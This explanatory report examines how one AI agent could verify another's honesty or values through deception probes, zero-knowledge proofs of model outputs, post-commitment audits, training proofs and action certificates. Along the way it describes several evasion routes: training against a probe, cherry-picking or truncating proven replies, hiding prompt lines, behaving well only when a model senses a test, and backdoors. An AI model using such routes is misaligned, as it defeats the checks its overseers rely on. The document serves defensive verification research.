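Seven of the eight models came from *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), whose own probes did much worse. Its two probes had median accuracies of 85% and 81% on models instructed to lie, counting lies and honest answers equally. On models trained to lie, these fell to 52% and 65%, where guessing gives 50%. Part of the problem was the threshold for calling an answer a lie, because AUROC, which does not depend on a threshold, was still 75% for both probes. The later probes had far more varied training data, which probably explains much of the improvement.

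Whether a probe is useful to A can depend on how its threshold is set. In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported a probe that caught at least 96% of lies with 1% false alarms. Cooney and colleagues found an error in how the released code set the threshold, and with the error corrected, the probe caught 73.2%. Passing the probe would multiply A's odds by about 25 at the reported rate but only by 3.7 at the corrected rate, so A should refuse.

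Probes often fail on kinds of lies that were not in their training data. Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, tested six detectors on lies that four open models told in a range of settings. When set to flag 1% of honest answers, no detector caught as many as half of the lies on any model. False claims of ignorance were especially hard to detect. The lie and the honest answer were often the same sentence, "I do not know the answer", and several detectors tracked the wording of a denial more than the model's knowledge. One standard probe had an AUROC of 12% on these lies, so it usually rated the honest answer as more deceptive.

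*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) offers one explanation for scores below 50%. Researchers often fit a probe to examples where the model is supposed to tell the truth. The true answer is then always the expected answer, so the data can't show which of the two the probe has learned to detect. If it detects the expected answer, its results will be backwards when the model is supposed to lie.

In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) recommend giving up on a universal probe for deception. In their tests, the best single probe improved AUROC by about 3 percentage points, while choosing the best probe for each type of deception improved it by about 11. This advice is useful to a company that knows which kind of deception it fears, but A would have to guess what kind of lie B might tell.

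B's owner could also train B to defeat the probe. The FAR.AI team argues that ordinary training puts little pressure on models to evade probes, and that suppressing internal representations tends to damage a model's abilities. These arguments are less reassuring if the owner trains B directly against a copy of the probe, which Cooney and colleagues did not test. A should therefore have B commit cryptographically to its weights before A reveals the probe. Cooney and colleagues fitted their probes separately to each model, and if A does the same, it also has to wait until B has committed before fitting the probe.

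### What a check could confirm

The table lists four predicates that are narrower than "B has acceptable values" but might be possible for A to check. It orders them roughly by how much each guarantees beyond the cases A has examined.

| Predicate | Example | What it captures of "acceptable values" | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on a test set | "This model answered 990 of these 1,000 questions acceptably" | B's behaviour on those questions | Behaviour on other inputs, and whether B recognised the test |
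| Probe reading on a test set | "The probe's score stayed below the threshold on all 1,000 answers" | Whether B showed familiar signs of lying in those answers | Unfamiliar kinds of lies, and goals that B is unaware of in that setting |
| Record of training | "This code, these data and these random numbers produced these weights" | What B's training rewarded | Which goals B learned from it |
| Formal proof about a component | "This system cannot pay out more than 1 unit without A's signature" | One limit on B's actions, whatever its motives | Everything outside that limit |

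A record of training gives some evidence about B's behaviour in every setting, because the same training shaped all of it. But a model can learn the wrong goal from training that looked right. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* cites cases of this, known as goal misgeneralisation, in which a model acts competently in a new setting but pursues a goal its designers did not intend.

A formal proof about a component shows the least about B's values, but it may be enough for A. If a proven payment limit cuts A's possible loss from 8 to 1, trusting B is worth 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1, so A has to be more than one-third sure of B, rather than more than 80% sure. At even odds, A could hand over the task without learning anything about B's values. But the proof would have to cover every way B could cause a larger loss, and a payment limit would not stop B from selling A's data.

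## How a zero-knowledge proof about a model works and what it costs

Suppose A settles for checking one of these narrower predicates, such as a score on 300 questions. B commits cryptographically to its weights and sends its answers. B could have passed the questions to a better-behaved model, so A needs proof that the committed weights produced the answers. A zero-knowledge proof can provide this without revealing the weights. In 2024, proving a single pass through a 13-billion-parameter model took 13 minutes. The systems of late 2026 handle larger models in a minute or two, but they differ in what they hide, and some prove less about a reply than one might assume.

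### Completeness, soundness and zero knowledge

Such a proof needs three properties. Completeness means the verifier accepts every true statement if both sides follow the protocol. Soundness means the verifier accepts a false statement only with negligible probability, whatever the prover does. Zero knowledge means the verifier learns nothing except that the statement is true.

Cryptographers make the last definition exact by requiring a simulator, a program that is given only the public statement but produces records of the conversation that the verifier cannot tell from real ones. If A could have written the conversation itself, then A cannot have learned anything about B's weights by having it with B. In the marble protocol, for example, Bob sees nine pairs of equal random numbers and one pair of equal totals, and he could make up such a list himself.

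The marble protocol has poor soundness because it fails to catch a false claim by Alice one time in ten. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system for proving what a language model computed and puts the chance of missing a false claim at 2^−103, or about one in 10^31.

With commitments, A needs slightly more than soundness. A hash function maps a vast number of different files to the same short string, so for any answer B wants, there are probably weights that match B's commitment and produce that answer, though B has no feasible way to find them. The proof therefore has to show that B knows such weights, not just that they exist. Cryptographers call this guarantee knowledge soundness.

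The zero-knowledge guarantee covers only the proof. A still reads B's answers, which can reveal a good deal, including the reservation price B was keeping private.

### Turning the model into equations

A proof needs an exact statement, but language models normally compute with floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits and round off the rest. Because of this rounding, the result of a sum depends on the order of the additions. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 + 4 comes to 1,000 if the computer adds from left to right, because it rounds 1,004 down each time, but 1,010 if it adds the two 4s first. On a server, the order can change with the software and with the number of requests handled at once. Solberg points out that one changed token changes every later token in the reply.

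B must therefore first replace its model with a version that uses only integers. For example, a weight of 0.37 becomes 95 in units of 1/256. Sable stores every weight as an integer between −127 and 127, with a power of two as the scale for each column of weights. It also specifies every later rounding step, including those used to choose the next token.

B then writes the computation as equations between integers. Additions and multiplications translate directly, but rounding takes a little more work. To divide 1,003 by 16 and round to the nearest integer, B supplies the answer y = 63 and a remainder r = 3, which satisfy 1,003 + 8 = 16y + r. The equation also holds for y = 60 and r = 51, so B must also show that r lies between 0 and 15.

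All of this arithmetic is done modulo a prime, so numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. Sable's prime is about 2^31, or a little over 2 billion, which is small enough for a graphics processor (GPU) to handle quickly. But wrapping gives B a way to cheat, because an equation such as 9 + 4 = 1 can hold on a clock and be false for ordinary integers. Sable therefore attaches bounds to every equation to keep both sides below the prime. The largest sums in its linear layers add 2^15 products of 8-bit integers and stay under 2^29, well below the prime.

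For a model with 32 billion parameters and a sequence of 16,384 tokens, B has to commit to a list of about 600 billion intermediate values. Sending the list to A would be impractical and would reveal the weights, so A needs a way to check the equations without reading it.

### Sumcheck by hand

Much of the checking reduces to claims that a very long sum has a certain value. Sumcheck, which Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan published in 1992, lets A verify such a claim without adding up the terms.

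Take g(x, y) = 2x + xy + 3. B claims that the values of g at the four points where x and y are each 0 or 1 add up to 17. (The values are 3, 3, 5 and 6.) B first adds over y and keeps x as a variable X, which gives g(X, 0) + g(X, 1) = 5X + 6. B sends this expression to A. A evaluates it at X = 0 and X = 1, gets 6 and 11, and checks that they add up to 17.

A then picks a random challenge, say 4, and computes 5 × 4 + 6 = 26. B must now prove a smaller claim, that g(4, 0) + g(4, 1) = 26. B sends g(4, X) = 4X + 11. A checks that 11 + 15 = 26, picks a second random challenge, say 7, and computes 4 × 7 + 11 = 39. Finally, A computes g(4, 7) = 8 + 28 + 3 = 39 for itself. The numbers match, so A accepts.

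Now suppose B claims a sum of 18. The honest message 5X + 6 would fail, so B has to send a different line, such as 6X + 6, whose values 6 and 12 add up to 18. But two different lines meet in at most one point, and these two meet at X = 0. At A's challenge of 4, B's line gives 30, while the true sum is 26. B now has to defend the false claim that the sum is 30. It can send 8X + 11, whose values 11 and 19 add up to 30, but at A's challenge of 7 this line gives 67. A's own calculation of g(4, 7) still gives 39, so A rejects.

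B escapes detection only if a challenge falls where a false line crosses the true one. If A draws its challenges from N numbers, the chance of this over two rounds is at most 2/N. For n variables and polynomials of degree d in each, the chance is at most nd/N. Sable draws its challenges from about 2^124 possible values.

B must also send each message before it learns the challenge. If it knew that the first challenge would be 4, it could claim a sum of 24 and send 4X + 10. The line's values at X = 0 and X = 1 are 10 and 14, which add up to 24, and at X = 4 it gives the true value of 26. B could then finish honestly, and A would accept a false sum.

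Most practical systems don't use live challenges. Instead, B computes each challenge by hashing everything it has sent so far. Changing a message changes the challenge, so B cannot fit a message to a challenge. But B can keep trying in private, and its chance of success grows with the number of attempts. If B could compute 2^60 hashes, Sable's error of 2^−103 would rise to at most 2^−43, or about one in 9 trillion.

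For four terms, sumcheck is more trouble than adding them up. For a billion terms, it takes 30 rounds.

### Matrix products, table lookups and the commitment

Most of the work in running a language model is matrix multiplication. In each layer, the model multiplies a matrix of inputs, H, by a matrix of weights, W, to get a matrix of outputs, U. To check every entry of U, A would have to repeat the multiplication. The proof instead treats each matrix as a polynomial that matches the matrix at its entries and is also defined at other points. If even one entry of U is wrong, its polynomial differs from the correct one almost everywhere, so checking one random point is enough. The correct value at that point is a sum of products of values from H and W, which B can prove by sumcheck.

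The proof takes much less computation than it might seem to. One matrix multiplication in Qwen2.5-32B, the open model on which Solberg mainly tests Sable, multiplies H, which has 4,096 rows of 5,120 numbers, by a 5,120 by 27,648 weight matrix, W. Computing the result directly takes about 580 billion multiplications of individual numbers. The work of proving it grows only with the number of entries in H and W, which is about 160 million.

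In the worked example, A finished by computing g(4, 7). Here A needs the value of H at one random point and the value of W at another. H came out of the previous step of the network, so B has to prove its value next. The proof runs backwards in this way, layer by layer, from the reply to the prompt, which A knows.

Between the matrix products, a network applies functions such as exponentials, which are awkward to write as short polynomial equations. B and A instead fix a table of all the permitted input-output pairs, and B proves that every pair it used is in the table. Random numbers first compress each pair into a single number. Suppose the table then contains 2, 3 and 5, and the model used 2, 5 and 2. B commits to its counts, two uses of 2, none of 3 and one of 5. A picks a random Z, say 7, and the proof compares two sums:

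- one term for each use: 1/(7 − 2) + 1/(7 − 5) + 1/(7 − 2) = 0.9
- one term for each table entry, times its count: 2/(7 − 2) + 0/(7 − 3) + 1/(7 − 5) = 0.9

If B had used 4, which is not in the table, in place of the second 2, the first sum would be about 1.03. B could pick counts that make the sums agree at Z = 7, but it has to commit to the counts before it learns Z, and no counts work for more than a few values of Z. If B used the same forbidden value a number of times equal to the prime, wrapping would make those terms add up to zero. The 16,384-token proof needs about 700 billion lookups, hundreds of times the prime, so Sable splits them into chunks small enough to rule this out.

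The value of W has to come from the weights that B committed to. A would need the whole file to check a plain hash of it, so B encodes each column of weights as a list twice as long, using a code that makes the lists for any two different columns differ in more than half of their positions. B then hashes the lists piece by piece into a tree, and the commitment is a short string derived from the top of the tree. B can later open any position, and A can use the hashes along its branch to check that the entry was there from the start. Sable opens 153 random positions in every column's list. Together with one more round of sumcheck, these openings tie the value of W to the committed weights.

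### What the proofs have cost

Proving remains far slower than running the model. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) give several reasons in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*. AI chips get their speed from low-precision matrix units, which provers barely used until very recently. The prover must also encode and hash every intermediate value. These values often do not fit in the chip's memory, so the prover has to move them in and out or recompute them.

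zkLLM, which Sun, Li and Zhang published in 2024, took 803 seconds to prove one pass of 2,048 tokens through a 13-billion-parameter model. Sable takes 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens through a model more than twice that size. Solberg finds Sable 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM per parameter and token, although part of that gain comes from a newer GPU.

Anthropic's FlashProve handles the largest model of the three. *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (Anthropic, 2026) presents it as a way to confirm that a provider, or a service that routes requests between providers, has not secretly substituted another model. Anthropic tested it on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters but uses about 17 billion of them for each token. According to Constantin's *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (2026), the only earlier proof for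 that model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. FlashProve proves about 110 tokens per second on one Nvidia H100 chip, more than 5,000 times as fast.

| System | Model | Proving time on one GPU | Size of proof | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion parameters | 803 s for 2,048 tokens | under 0.2 MB | Yes |
| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5-32B | 92.5 s for 4,096 tokens | about 141 MB | No |
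| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | about 220 s for 24 requests of 1,024 tokens | about 19 MB per request | Yes |

FlashProve's speed depends on handling many requests together. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) reports 111 tokens per second for a batch of 24 requests but only 17 for a single one, so A would wait about a minute for one proof. B also has to commit to the weights once per model, which takes about 39 minutes.

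A Sable proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model on the same tokens. In *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, Pogorelec (2026) reports that a FlashProve proof takes about 72 times as long, rising to 94 times at the heaviest load. The baselines differ because Solberg compares Sable with his own program for running the integer model, while Anthropic compares FlashProve with a widely used serving program running an 8-bit floating-point version.

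If each question in A's 300-question test comes to 4,096 tokens with its reply, B can prove the test in 75 batches of four. Sable proves each batch in 253 seconds, so the test takes about 5.3 hours, compared with 7.7 hours if B proves the sequences one at a time. At the GPU price Solberg uses, which works out to 6.4 cents for a single 4,096-token proof, the batched test costs about $13. B could also spread the batches over ten GPUs and finish in about half an hour. Solberg's verifier takes 19 to 56 seconds per proof on one processor core, so A would need about 24 to 70 minutes to check 75 proofs.

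Even a perfect check is worth only 1 unit to A at even odds, so a proof of this size makes sense only if a unit is worth more than about $13 and the predicate is strong enough evidence of B's honesty.

The time Sable takes grows faster than the length of a reply, because each token attends to all the earlier ones. One sequence of 16,384 tokens takes 398 seconds, compared with 253 seconds for the same number of tokens in four separate sequences. This matters for models that reason at length before they answer.

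Proving how B was trained is harder still. Xia and colleagues studied a light form of fine-tuning that changes only a small add-on to the model. They report that proving one step takes two to four minutes for models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. Proving a thousand steps would take 34 to 69 hours, and training a leading model from scratch involves far more computation.

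### What the proof gives away

In the sumcheck example, A learned something about g, namely that g(4, X) = 4X + 11. A zero-knowledge version masks g by adding a random polynomial whose sum B has fixed in advance. This polynomial plays the same role as Alice's random marbles. Sable leaves out this masking. Its proofs expose parts of the computation and open the committed weights at new random places each time.

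Each opened entry gives A a linear equation in the weights, and once A has half the entries for a column, it can solve for all of that column's weights. Solberg calculates that this takes about 19,000 proofs. A's test of 300 questions would reveal only about 0.3% of the entries, but 250 such tests would be enough, and several verifiers could pool their results. An AI that refuses to hand over its weights therefore could not safely use Sable for long, and Solberg recommends it only for models whose weights are already public.

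Adding zero knowledge may take the prover little extra work. Dalal's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes VEIL, a tool that adds it to proof systems of Sable's general type and makes the prover's work only about 3% longer. Solberg notes that Sable would still need its own analysis because it processes the model in pieces.

FlashProve hides the model's weights. Its commitment can be used for up to 688,127 batches, or about 16 million requests at 24 per batch. Anthropic and its partners proved the protocol's completeness, soundness and zero knowledge in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. They wrote a slow verifier in Lean and a fast one in C++, and the two agreed on every test proof. Pogorelec says Anthropic does not promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all match, so somebody has to compare them by hand.

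The prover program has no machine-checked proof of correctness, which leaves B with more of the remaining software risk than A. A bug in how the prover generates random numbers could expose B's weights. A relies instead on the verifier, which, if sound, rejects false statements whatever program produced them.

Anthropic calls FlashProve "intermediate progress". Neither Anthropic nor any other lab plans to deploy the system, according to Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic працює над системою для підтвердження ідентичності моделей штучного інтелекту*.

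### One token or a whole reply

Solberg explains that by default, each FlashProve proof covers only one token, the one the model ranks highest after a text of up to 1,024 tokens. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but the check is looser than requiring that the model rank each token first. News reports describe FlashProve more broadly, as proving that a reply came from a particular model.

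One token is enough if A asks yes-or-no questions. FlashProve could prove 300 such answers in 13 batches, or about 48 minutes on one chip. But B would have to answer without reasoning first, and it might choose differently if it could reason. Proving 300 replies of 500 tokens, one token at a time, would take 150,000 proofs and about 16 days.

Sable proves a whole reply in one pass. A language model's output at each position depends only on the text up to that position, so B can run the finished text through the model once and prove every choice of token together. The proof also covers where the reply stops, so B can't cut the reply short and still have a valid proof. With FlashProve, if the model wrote "I would refuse if anyone were watching", B could send A only "I would refuse", and it would be accepted as a complete reply.

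Models often pick tokens partly at random, so B could also generate a hundred replies and prove only the most appealing one. Sable prevents this by deriving the random choices from a number that A supplies. B can still refuse to answer until A sends a number that produces a reply B likes, so Solberg suggests counting refusals. A could also ask B to always pick the top-ranked token, which removes the randomness.

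A must also see the entire input. In peralice's experiment, adding one line about a benchmark made a model cheat far less often. If B could secretly add a line like that before A's question, it could produce a valid proof of a misleading answer. Sable's verifier rejects a proof that covers hidden text.

### What exact arithmetic costs in accuracy

Rounding every weight and intermediate value to an integer changes the model. On ordinary text, Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B and the 16-bit original rank the same token first at 86.3% of positions. The Sable version's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, is 8.3% higher than the original's, compared with 0.7% for a standard 8-bit floating-point version. Solberg attributes about a third of the gap to the 8-bit numbers in the attention step. Using wider numbers there would increase proving time by an estimated 30% to 68%.

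FlashProve's integer model and the 16-bit model have different top tokens at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another.

Small disagreements add up over a reply. If they were independent, Sable's model and the original would write the same first ten tokens only 23% of the time. Many disagreements probably fall where several words would do equally well, so the two models can write different sentences of about the same quality. Solberg found that integer versions of two other models scored within 1.6 percentage points of the originals on a broad exam and within 1.7 on school mathematics. Nobody seems to have measured whether rounding changes a model's answers to questions about harm or honesty.

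B can remove the mismatch by using the integer model for all its work. A would then be testing the model that B uses, provided B keeps using it. The integer model need not be slow. Solberg's program generates text for a single user slightly faster than the 8-bit floating-point version does, and at 79% of that version's speed when serving 32 requests at once.

In an integer model, an intermediate value can also leave its permitted range. Sable's function then has no defined result, and even an honest B cannot produce a proof. This did not happen in any of Solberg's tests on ordinary inputs, so A can count any missing proof as a wrong answer with little risk of penalizing an honest B.

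### Proving the model that a company already runs

In *FlashProve-Next*, independent researcher Song (2026) objects to the integer substitute altogether. The system is separate from Anthropic's despite its name. Companies serve their models in floating point, so an honest provider may be unable to prove its reply if the integer version would have chosen another token. Whether a proof arrives then depends on hidden values inside the model, so failures to provide one leak information over many requests.

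FlashProve-Next keeps the normal floating-point model and records its intermediate values. After the reply, B commits to the record and proves only a random sample of its steps. The proof compares each sampled step with a reference calculation on the recorded inputs and allows for that step's rounding error, so errors do not build up from layer to layer. In tests on five models, honest computation never fell outside the permitted error in almost 4 million checks. Repeated use does not weaken the commitment to the weights.

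Sampling saves work but can miss some cheating. At the default setting, the guarantee applies only if at least half of the computation, measured by work, or half of the generated tokens break the rules. If half of the steps are bad, 105 random samples miss all of them with probability 2^−105. Even a prover that makes 2^64 attempts then succeeds with probability at most 2^−41. The system draws 105 samples from each of three separate pools, or 315 in all. Lowering the threshold from a half to a tenth requires 2,073 samples in all and about 6.6 times the proving work.

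The prototype is also slow. One proof for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds of GPU time, under a setting with a weaker guarantee than the default. A test on a 30-billion-parameter model was faster but left the sampled weights public.

Song designed these thresholds to catch companies that save money by using a cheaper model, which usually changes most of the computation. In a test of values, A is concerned that B could run the real model in full and then change one word of its reply from "accept" to "refuse". Song says FlashProve-Next is not guaranteed to catch such small changes, so A needs a proof that covers every token of the answer.

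## From a proved score to a claim about values

Suppose B supplies a proof for every token of its replies to A's 300 questions, and A finds all 300 replies acceptable. A can then be practically certain that the committed model gave those replies. But the proof covers only those replies, and A wants to know what B will do with other tasks. How much A can infer about those tasks depends mostly on when B first saw the questions and on whether the tasks resemble the questions.

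### Proved scores on known questions

*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) is an early demonstration of a proved test score. A company keeps its weights private but publishes a hash of them. For each question in a public test, it also publishes the model's output and a proof that weights with that hash produced it. South and colleagues tried this on small models, from a handwritten-digit classifier to a language model patterned on GPT-2.

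The company can also prove only the total score and hide the separate outputs, since a rival could use them to train a copy. But a total can hide uneven performance. South and colleagues give the example of a face recognition system whose overall accuracy hides much better results on white and male faces than on others. Similarly, if A learned only that B answered 297 of 300 questions acceptably, it could not tell whether the three failures were on the questions with the most money at stake.

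A more serious weakness of a public test is that the company can study the questions before it settles on a model. In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) built models that could pass an audit requiring 99% accuracy but scored under 30% on fresh examples from the same source. The certified score was true, and the cryptography worked as designed. But the owner had prepared the model using the audit questions, so the score didn't predict how the model would do on others.

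Most of these models were decision trees, which sort cases by a series of simple comparisons, and the data were tables of records such as credit histories. Luck and colleagues have only preliminary evidence for neural networks, so nobody knows how large the gap could be for a language model. They also examined nine published certification schemes and found six at least partly exposed. Three of the six count as exposed because their designers suggest using public data and do not say when the auditor reveals the questions.

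Two further proofs would not close the gap. The owner could prove that it ran the agreed training program, but it would still have chosen the training data. The auditor could ask for proof that the training data statistically resemble the audit data, but Luck and colleagues prove that an owner can always pass one standard test, which compares averages.

### Drawing the questions after the commitment

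The fix is to make the audit questions independent of the model. In Luck and colleagues' "commit-sample-prove" protocol, B commits to its weights, A then draws questions at random from some source, and B proves its score on them. B cannot have fitted its weights to questions drawn after it committed, so its score is a fair estimate of how it would do across the whole source.

Luck and colleagues prove that this works with any secure commitment and any suitable zero-knowledge proof. The proof is difficult because switching weights after a practical commitment is infeasible but not strictly impossible. They imagine running the prover again from just after it committed, with a fresh set of questions. If the prover used the same weights both times, those weights must be good enough to pass on new questions. If it used different weights, it has broken the commitment, which they assume is infeasible.

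A random sample still gives only an estimate, so A has to allow a margin, δ. If A wants an error rate of at most t, it sets the pass mark at t + δ. Models with a true error rate of at most t should pass, and those with a rate above t + 2δ should fail. For n questions, the chance of a wrong verdict is at most 2e^(−2nδ²). With 10,000 questions and a margin of 2 percentage points, this chance is less than one in 1,000. If A wants at most 1% errors, it passes any model that gets up to 3% of the questions wrong, and can conclude that the model's true error rate is no higher than 5%. Halving the margin takes four times as many questions for the same bound.

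A can use each set of questions only once, because after the audit B's owner knows them and can prepare its next model for them. Luck and colleagues suggest gathering fresh data each time, auditing continuously on real users' data, or hiding the questions during the audit with secure multiparty computation, which lets parties compute a joint result while keeping their inputs secret from each other. A can easily write new questions, but the score then describes B's behaviour on the kind of question A thinks to write, which may differ from the tasks B will face.

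### Commit-then-challenge for a language model

Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, work out the same order of steps for language models:

1. A fixes the objective, which is a rule for computing a score from the model's outputs, and the range of scores it will accept. B turns the model's architecture and the objective into a public set of equations.
2. B commits to its weights.
3. A chooses the questions and sends them to B.
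4. B runs the committed model on them, sends the score, and proves layer by layer that the score is correct. A accepts if every check passes and the score falls within the range.

The standard objective is loss, which measures how unlikely a given text is under the model. If a reply has three tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the probability of the whole reply is 0.36, and the loss is −ln 0.36, or about 1.02. A can write a desired reply, such as a refusal to cheat, and B proves how likely its model is to produce it.

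A has to choose the objective carefully. Suppose the desired reply is "refuse" followed by 20 tokens of explanation. One model gives "refuse" a probability of only 1%, but gives each later token 95% once that word is in place, for an average loss of 0.268 per token. Another model gives "refuse" 99% and each later token 75%, for an average loss of 0.274. The model that almost never refuses gets the better score because its loss is lower. Liang and colleagues let the auditor mark which tokens count, so A could avoid this problem by scoring only the first word.

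For a text of 512 tokens, Liang and colleagues report proving times of 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. At the 13-billion model's rate, 300 questions would take about 11 hours. Checking each proof takes less than half a second. B also has to commit to the weights once, which takes about two to three and a half minutes for the smaller models. The proving times cover only the network's main operations, which Liang and colleagues timed separately on made-up numbers of the right dimensions and then added up. A complete proof for a real model could take longer.

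The design assumes that the auditor, A, follows the protocol but may try to extract secrets from what it receives. A might go further and choose questions whose scores would reveal private information about B. For example, a low loss on a passage is a common sign that a model memorised it, so A could find out whether B was trained on a particular document. B can refuse such questions, but if it can refuse any question, it can also refuse any set it would fail. The two agents therefore need to agree beforehand which questions are allowed, and A should count any refusal to answer an allowed question as a failure.

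Loss suits replies that A can write in advance. If B writes freely, someone has to score its replies, and if B also wants to keep them private, it must run the scoring program itself and prove the score. Liao, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *VRMaaS*, built part of what this would need, a system that proves the score a committed reward model (a network that rates replies) gave to a piece of text. The system takes 50 to 206 seconds with reward models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. The proof does not cover the conversion of the text into a list of numbers. Liao and colleagues also say they do not prove that the reward model is unbiased or aligned. A would have to supply a reward model it trusts and, as with a probe, reveal it only after B has committed.

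### How much a clean sample proves

If A draws n questions at random after B has committed, and B fails on a share r of all the questions in the source, the chance that B fails none of the n is (1 − r)^n. For r = 1% and the 300 replies, that is 4.9%. If B failed none of the 300, A can therefore conclude, at 95% confidence, that B's failure rate is below 1%. In general, n questions without a failure put the rate below about 3/n at the same confidence, so ruling out a failure rate of one in a million takes about 3 million questions.

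The 95% means that a model that fails at least 1% of the time would pass the test less than 5% of the time. It is not the probability that B is safe. If every dishonest agent fails at least 1% of the questions, then f, the pass rate of dishonest agents in A's bet, is below 5%. At even odds, A needs f to be below 25%, which takes only 138 questions.

How low the failure rate must be depends on how much A loses from a failure. Suppose B sometimes fails at a task, rather than being honest or dishonest as a whole. If A gains 2 units from a success and loses 8 from a failure, it breaks even at a failure rate of 20%, and 14 answers without a failure are enough to rule out a higher rate at 95% confidence. If A loses 2 million units from a failure, it breaks even at about one failure in a million, and ruling out a higher rate takes about 3 million answers without a failure. At Sable's speed and price,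 proving that many answers would take one GPU about six years and cost about $130,000. Sable's proofs would also have exposed B's weights long before the end.

Demanding a perfect score rejects some good agents. An agent that fails one question in 1,000 on average has a 74% chance of answering 300 without a failure. A could instead ask 473 questions and allow one failure, which gives the same assurance that the failure rate is below 1%. The good agent would then pass 92% of the time.

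A must also limit the number of attempts. If B's owner can submit 20 different models that each fail 1% of the time, there is a 63% chance that at least one will answer 300 questions perfectly. The owner could then present that model and say nothing about the other 19.

### Tasks outside the sample

These figures apply only to the source that A drew from. Suppose A takes its questions from records of past deals, none worth more than 100 units. Even 3 million clean answers would put no limit on how often B cheats on deals worth 10,000. If only one in 10,000 deals in the source is large, 300 questions have a 3% chance of including any. A can correct this by drawing 300 questions from the large deals alone. It can't do this for situations that are missing from its records and that it hasn't thought of.

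The calculation also fails if B deliberately behaves well until the stakes are high. Committing first prevents B's owner from fitting the weights to the questions, but the committed model can still judge whether each question is a test, which many current models do well. Suppose B cheats only when it believes it can really gain more than 1,000 units. Its failure rate could be zero on A's questions and 100% on real deals of that size, with the same weights throughout. The theorem of Luck and colleagues does not apply here, because it assumes that the questions come from the same source as the situations A cares about, and B can tell the two apart.

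More questions do not help with such agents, or with a planted backdoor whose trigger never appears in the source.

### Proving how the model was trained

A proved record of B's training would be evidence about B in situations that no question covered. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) describes Kaizen, a system that proves each training step and merges the proofs as it goes. The final proof is small and takes about a tenth of a second to check, however many steps the training had.

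Producing a proof of training is slow. For an image classifier with 10 million parameters, learning from 16 images at a time, the preprint reports 22 minutes per step. Liang and colleagues quote about 15 minutes from the published version. At 15 minutes per step, 10,000 steps would take just over 100 days, and the largest language models have tens of thousands of times as many parameters. Proofs of light fine-tuning are closer to practical. Xia and colleagues list a system called VFT with reported times of 17 to 31 seconds per step on two to four GPUs. A thousand steps would then take about five to nine hours, but they don't give the model's size.

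Even a complete and accurate record of training would not establish B's values. Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025), in *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity*, point out that the prover can run the training algorithm correctly and still bias the model by choosing the random seed or training data.

Tan and colleagues propose proving the result of training instead of the process. For some kinds of model, training amounts to finding the lowest point of a single bowl-shaped curve, so the owner can prove that its model is close to the mathematically best answer. The computation needed for the proof no longer depends on the number of training steps, and a biased seed can do little harm. But the curve for a large neural network is not bowl-shaped. The method also would not remove bias from the data, because the best answer is only the best for the data supplied.

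A would therefore also want evidence about the data. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes *ZkAudit*, in which the owner commits to the data and weights and proves that training on that data produced those weights. Auditors can later choose a function and receive a proof of its result. A could use this to count the training examples that reward breaking an agreement, if it can write a program to recognise them. Luck and colleagues suggest having people outside the company sign the records they contribute, so that the owner cannot invent or duplicate them, but leave an efficient design to future work. Even with sound data and a fair seed, goal misgeneralisation would still be possible.

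### Certificates for single actions

A may not need to know B's values if it can check each action before it takes effect. In *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, Gabbay (2026) proposes that an agent attach a certificate to an action, with a proof that the action obeys an agreed policy. Somebody writes the policy as a logical formula, a compiler turns the formula into equations, and the agent proves that its action satisfies them. The receiving system rejects the action if the proof fails. The certificate names the policy, the action and the version of the checking program, and the proof can keep some of the data private.

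In Gabbay's translation, a true statement becomes 0 and a false one becomes a positive number. "x equals y" becomes (x − y)², "and" becomes addition, and "or" becomes multiplication. Suppose B may pay only the amount on an invoice, and only to account 17 or account 23. With payment p, invoice i and account r, the policy becomes:

(p − i)² + (r − 17)²(r − 23)²

If B pays 40 on an invoice for 40 to account 23, the result is 0, and B can prove compliance. If B pays 41 to that account, the result is 1. If B pays 40 to account 20, the result is 81. The result is the sum of one part for the amount and one for the account. Neither part can be negative, so the sum is 0 only if both the amount and the account are right. This relies on ordinary integers, because in arithmetic that wraps around, two positive numbers can add up to 0.

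If A can see the payment, the invoice and the account number, it can do this sum itself and needs no certificate. The proof is useful when B has to keep something private, such as an invoice from another customer. But B supplies the private data, so a proof that the payment matches an invoice does not show that the invoice is genuine unless the policy also requires the issuer's signature.

The certificate must also belong to the action in question. Liao and colleagues found that an ordinary proof of a model's output remained valid after they swapped six kinds of detail attached to it, such as which request the output answered. *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (2026) therefore ties the agent, request, circumstances and policy together in one proved statement. It also adds data showing that the proof is fresh, so that B cannot reuse an earlier approval.

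Gabbay doesn't report how much time or computation the proofs take. *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* (2026) reports measurements of a system in which agents exchange proofs, and notes that Aegis, the earlier proposal it builds on, had been evaluated only in a simulation with assumed proof times. A policy of a few equations is far smaller than a language model, so proving it should take much less computation than proving a model's reply.

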